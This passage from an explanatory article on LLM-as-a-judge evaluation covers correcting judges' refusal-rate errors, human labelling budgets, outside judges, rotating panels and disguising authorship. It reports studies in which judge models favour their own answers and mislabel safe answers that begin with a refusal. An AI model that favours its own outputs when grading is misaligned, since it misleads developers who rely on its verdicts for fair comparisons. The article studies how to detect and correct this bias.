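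The last term counts the answers that the judge wrongly calls refusals. Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

Suppose two models each refuse 70% of requests, and one of them is also the judge. The judge identifies both models' refusals equally well, but it misclassifies its own compliant or partly compliant answers as refusals more often than the other model's.

| | Judge's own answers | Other model's answers |
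|---|---|---|
| True refusal rate, θ | 70% | 70% |
| Refusals recognised, q₁ | 95% | 95% |
| Non-refusals recognised, q₀ | 80% | 92% |
| Reported rate, p | 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 72.5% | 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.08 × 0.30 = 68.9% |
| Corrected rate | (0.725 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.75 = 70% | (0.689 + 0.92 − 1) / 0.87 = 70% |

Without the correction, the judge's own model looks 3.6 points more cautious than its equal.

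Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied it to language models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They took Chatbot Arena comparisons with human votes, used a random tenth of them to estimate the error rates of GPT-4.1-mini as judge, and estimated the win rates of six models on the rest. The correction reduced the bias for all six.

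The denominator, q₁ + q₀ − 1, is Youden's J, a standard measure of a test's quality. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. When J is small, dividing by it magnifies every error in the estimates of p, q₁ and q₀.

The formula also helps little when a judge reports no failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that found only about a fifth of the problems in conversations with software agents that handled transactions. If such a judge raised no false alarms and reported problems in 3% of cases, the formula would put the true rate at about 15%. If it reported 0%, the formula would return 0% however many problems the judge missed, and only human labels could show whether there were any.

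### How many human labels it takes

A corrected rate is less certain than it looks, because the error rates are themselves estimates. In the example, suppose people label 200 of the judge's own answers and the full test has 2,000 cases. The variance formula in Lee and colleagues' paper gives the corrected rate a 95% confidence interval of about ±5.7 points. If the developer ignored the judge and used human labels on 200 randomly chosen cases, the interval would be ±6.4 points, only about 0.7 points wider on each side.

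If the whole test has only 200 cases, the corrected interval widens to about ±9.7 points, and labelling every answer by hand is clearly better. Lee and colleagues found that on Chatbot Arena, none of seven judges, after correction, gave a better estimate than the same number of human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, where judging was easier. Their formula implies that a judge equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers must be right at least 85% of the time before the corrected estimate can be better than one from human labels alone.

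### Separate labels for each model and type of answer

Using one set of error rates for every target can make the comparison worse, as it does in the example. The average of 80% and 92% is 86%, which gives corrected rates of 72.2% and 67.8%. The false gap grows from 3.6 points to 4.4 because the shared correction divides it by J without removing its cause.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much worse case in real data. He compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers, using two judges. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead, in percentage points:

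| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++ with separate labels | 14.9 | 13.7 |

Gemma was the better model, but the raw verdicts put Qwen ahead, and the shared correction made that error roughly twice as large or worse. The corrected confidence intervals excluded zero, so they would not have warned a reader that the result was wrong. The correction failed because both judges were far worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Mistral Large, for example, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's.

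Using separate error rates removed most of the error, but J was so low that the intervals were about 100 points wide. Another correction, PPI++, starts from the human labels for one model and adjusts them according to how the judge's verdicts differ between the labelled sample and the full test. PPI++ relies mostly on the human labels when the judge is poor. Here it put the right model ahead but overstated its lead.

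Fiedler recommends checking whether J differs between the target models before using shared error rates to correct their scores. The shared correction can still mislead when the models pass this check. In mathematics, the differences in J were small enough to be due to chance and the two models were practically tied, yet the shared correction put Gemma behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, both statistically significant gaps.

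The type of answer matters for a similar reason. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that process speech and other audio, people labelled 500 responses as safe or unsafe without seeing the judge's verdict or which model had answered. The judge mislabelled only 3 of the 186 unsafe responses as safe, but 43 of the 314 safe ones as unsafe. All 43 began with a clear refusal and went on to related but harmless content, such as advice on prevention. A target that refuses in this way would get a worse safety score from that judge than one that only refuses.

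Such differences can look like self-preference. Suppose the judge in the refusal example recognises 98% of fully compliant answers as non-refusals but only 50% of partly compliant ones, whoever wrote them. If partly compliant answers make up 37.5% of its own non-refusals and 12.5% of the other model's, its overall q₀ is 80% for its own answers and 92% for the other model's. The judge treats both models alike, and the gap comes from how often each one partly complies. Without labels for each type of answer, the developer couldn't distinguish this from favouritism. Targets differ in their mix of answers. In *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B refused substantially more often than DeepSeek-V3.2.

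A labelled sample also has to contain enough of each type of answer. If a model refuses 70% of requests, a random sample of 200 answers would include only about 60 non-refusals, the type on which the example judge makes most of its mistakes. Under Lee and colleagues' rule for the narrowest interval, the sample would have about 86 non-refusals and 114 refusals. The true types aren't known until someone reads the answers, so the developer might sort them with a rough classifier, draw more from the rarer groups, then weight each group by its real share of the answers. Without the weights, the estimated error rates could be wrong.

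These precautions are easy to skip when the savings are large. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 labelled pairs to correct GPT-5.4's verdicts on 65,704 pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers. The paper acknowledges that this correction assumes the same error rates throughout.

### An outside judge

Correcting the judge's verdicts does not remove w from the score. Removing w requires an outside generator, though a pool of generators like the one in *Silencer* reduces it. The other remedies deal with the judge.

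The easiest correction is to use a judge that is not one of the targets, which removes both s and c by design and needs no extra verdicts. The judge may still favor models from its own family, so it should also come from a different developer than the targets. Al Hasan and Biswas used judges from two families in their refusal audit, partly because a single family might share one view of what is safe. Awuni and colleagues found that a panel with one judge from the same family as a candidate gave a different outcome from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons.

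An outside judge may also be less accurate, and its average accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on a particular task. On one of the hard sets in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall accuracy of the seven judges, at 89.7%. But when the flaw was a missing qualification, it was right only 59.2% of the time, 11.3 points below the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. None of these flaws involved refusals, but the result suggests testing a safety judge on the cases that matter most, such as partial compliance, before relying on it.

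### Rotating the judges

A developer with several judges doesn't need every judge to mark every answer. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, shuffled the test cases and gave them to the judges in turn. With five judges, each marks a fifth of the answers, so the cost is about the same as for one judge if their prices are similar. Judges stricter than the panel's average then offset the more lenient ones.

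Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both answered and judged the MT-Bench questions. The researchers repeatedly drew small samples of the verdicts, allowing five per question, and checked how often a sample's top-ranked model differed from the whole panel's.

| Use of the five verdicts | Different model in first place |
|---|---|
| One judge marks everything | 51% |
| A random judge for each answer | 33% |
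| All five judges mark the same answer | 27% |
| Judges take turns | 20% |

Rotation does better than having all five judges mark one answer because it covers five different answers to each question. With 50 verdicts per question, the figure for rotation fell to 0.2%, but for a single judge it stayed at about half because more data can't remove a judge's bias. On a second benchmark, of simulated mental-health support, using a single judge changed the winner in 20% of samples. The other three methods, with five verdicts per scenario, never changed it.

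The study compares rotation with the panel's average, so it shows that rotation reproduces the panel's results with fewer resources, but not that those results are right. If all the judges are too easily impressed by an apology, rotation keeps that bias in full, and so would a majority vote among them.

Self-preference also affects the scores if the panel includes the target models. In the mental-health test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave itself 4.84 out of 5, which raised its panel average to 4.43 from the other four judges' average of about 4.33. Barring each model from judging itself creates another problem, because different panels then score the targets. Suppose one of three judges scores 3 points too high, one is neutral and one scores 3 points too low. Their errors cancel out for a model outside the panel, but the lenient judge's own answers, scored only by the other two, lose 1.5 points.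 It is simpler to choose a panel that contains none of the targets.

### Rewriting answers to hide their author

Sometimes the model being tested also has to be the judge, for example because no other model is good enough. If it favours its own answers because it recognises them, disguising them should reduce the bias. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) tested this with 2,086 multiple-choice questions about long texts. Five models each chose an option and explained why, then judged pairs in which only one answer was right. DeepSeek-V3 picked its own answer in 73% of its comparisons, but its answer was right in 66%.

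In one study, another model replaced two words in each judge's own explanation with synonyms. The judges then recognised their own answers less often, and they more often chose the other answer when their own was wrong. The same changes had much less effect on judges comparing two other models' answers. Thirty human annotators saw no difference in quality between the original and altered versions of 500 answers.

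Four additional judges improved by only 3 to 7 percentage points on the cases where their own answer was wrong, and three of them were still right only about a third of the time. Mistral-Small-24B improved most, but reduced recognition is unlikely to explain its gain, because it had picked out its own answers only 8% of the time before the change. Some judges may have had no self-preference to remove. When *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* substituted other models' losing answers, Llama 4 Scout still preferred its own by 6 to 8 points, but Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B did not.

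Hiding authorship can also make a judge less accurate. Across all cases, including those where the judge's own answer was right, it made six of nine judges more accurate but lowered DeepSeek-V3's accuracy by 2.8 points.

In a more thorough disguise, Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase the competing answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. Judges then recognized their own answers more often and showed more unmerited self-preference. They suggest that with no difference in style left, the judge chose the answer it agreed with.

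Rewriting therefore probably wouldn't stop a judge from favouring answers that refuse or comply when it would. It is also risky when the verdict depends on small details, since removing one warning or softening one instruction could change an answer's class. It requires an extra model call for each answer, and Mahbub and Feng did not test what happens when both answers are altered, as they would be in most pipelines.

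### Human audits

Of these remedies, only human labels compare a judge with something other than a model. At the dollar per question that Zheng and colleagues paid in 2023, 200 labels for each of two targets would cost $400 per grader, and specialists in dangerous subjects would cost more. The labelled answers have to come from the targets under test, so each new target needs a new sample, but a new judge can mark answers that people have already labelled.

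The correction treats the human graders' verdicts as the truth. This is reasonable for clear cases, especially if the graders don't know which model wrote an answer or what the judge decided. For borderline requests, the corrected score will depend on how the developer settles disagreements between the graders.

For most developers, an outside generator and an outside judge are the best starting point because they cost little extra. Human labels are most worth paying for when two targets perform similarly or when a release depends on an absolute rate. Rotation is a good addition if several suitable judges are available. The evidence for rewriting is too mixed to justify relying on rewriting alone.

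### What a report should disclose

Fiedler proposes a checklist for reporting results from model judges. Together with the problems specific to one-model pipelines and refusals, it suggests that a report should give:

- the model and version that wrote, vetted, reworded and judged the cases, and whether any of them is also a target or a target's sibling
- the number of cases that the generator declined to write and the number of answers that the judge declined to mark
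- the judge's full instructions, including how they define a refusal and treat partial compliance
- for pairwise judging, how often the verdict changed with the order of the answers and how the developer counted those pairs
- the raw and corrected scores, with the name of the correction
- the number of human labels for each target and type of answer, the resulting error rates, and whether any targets shared them
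- confidence intervals, with a note on whether they include the uncertainty from the human labels as well as from the test cases

Fiedler adds that when the judge's error rates are poor or differ between targets, developers should make a weaker claim instead of choosing the correction with the most favourable result. For the two models in the refusal example, a report would give raw rates of 72.5% and 68.9% and corrected rates of 70% for both. With 2,000 test cases and 200 human labels per model, the difference between the corrected rates is uncertain by about 7 points in either direction. The developer could report that the test found no difference, but not that the models refuse equally often.
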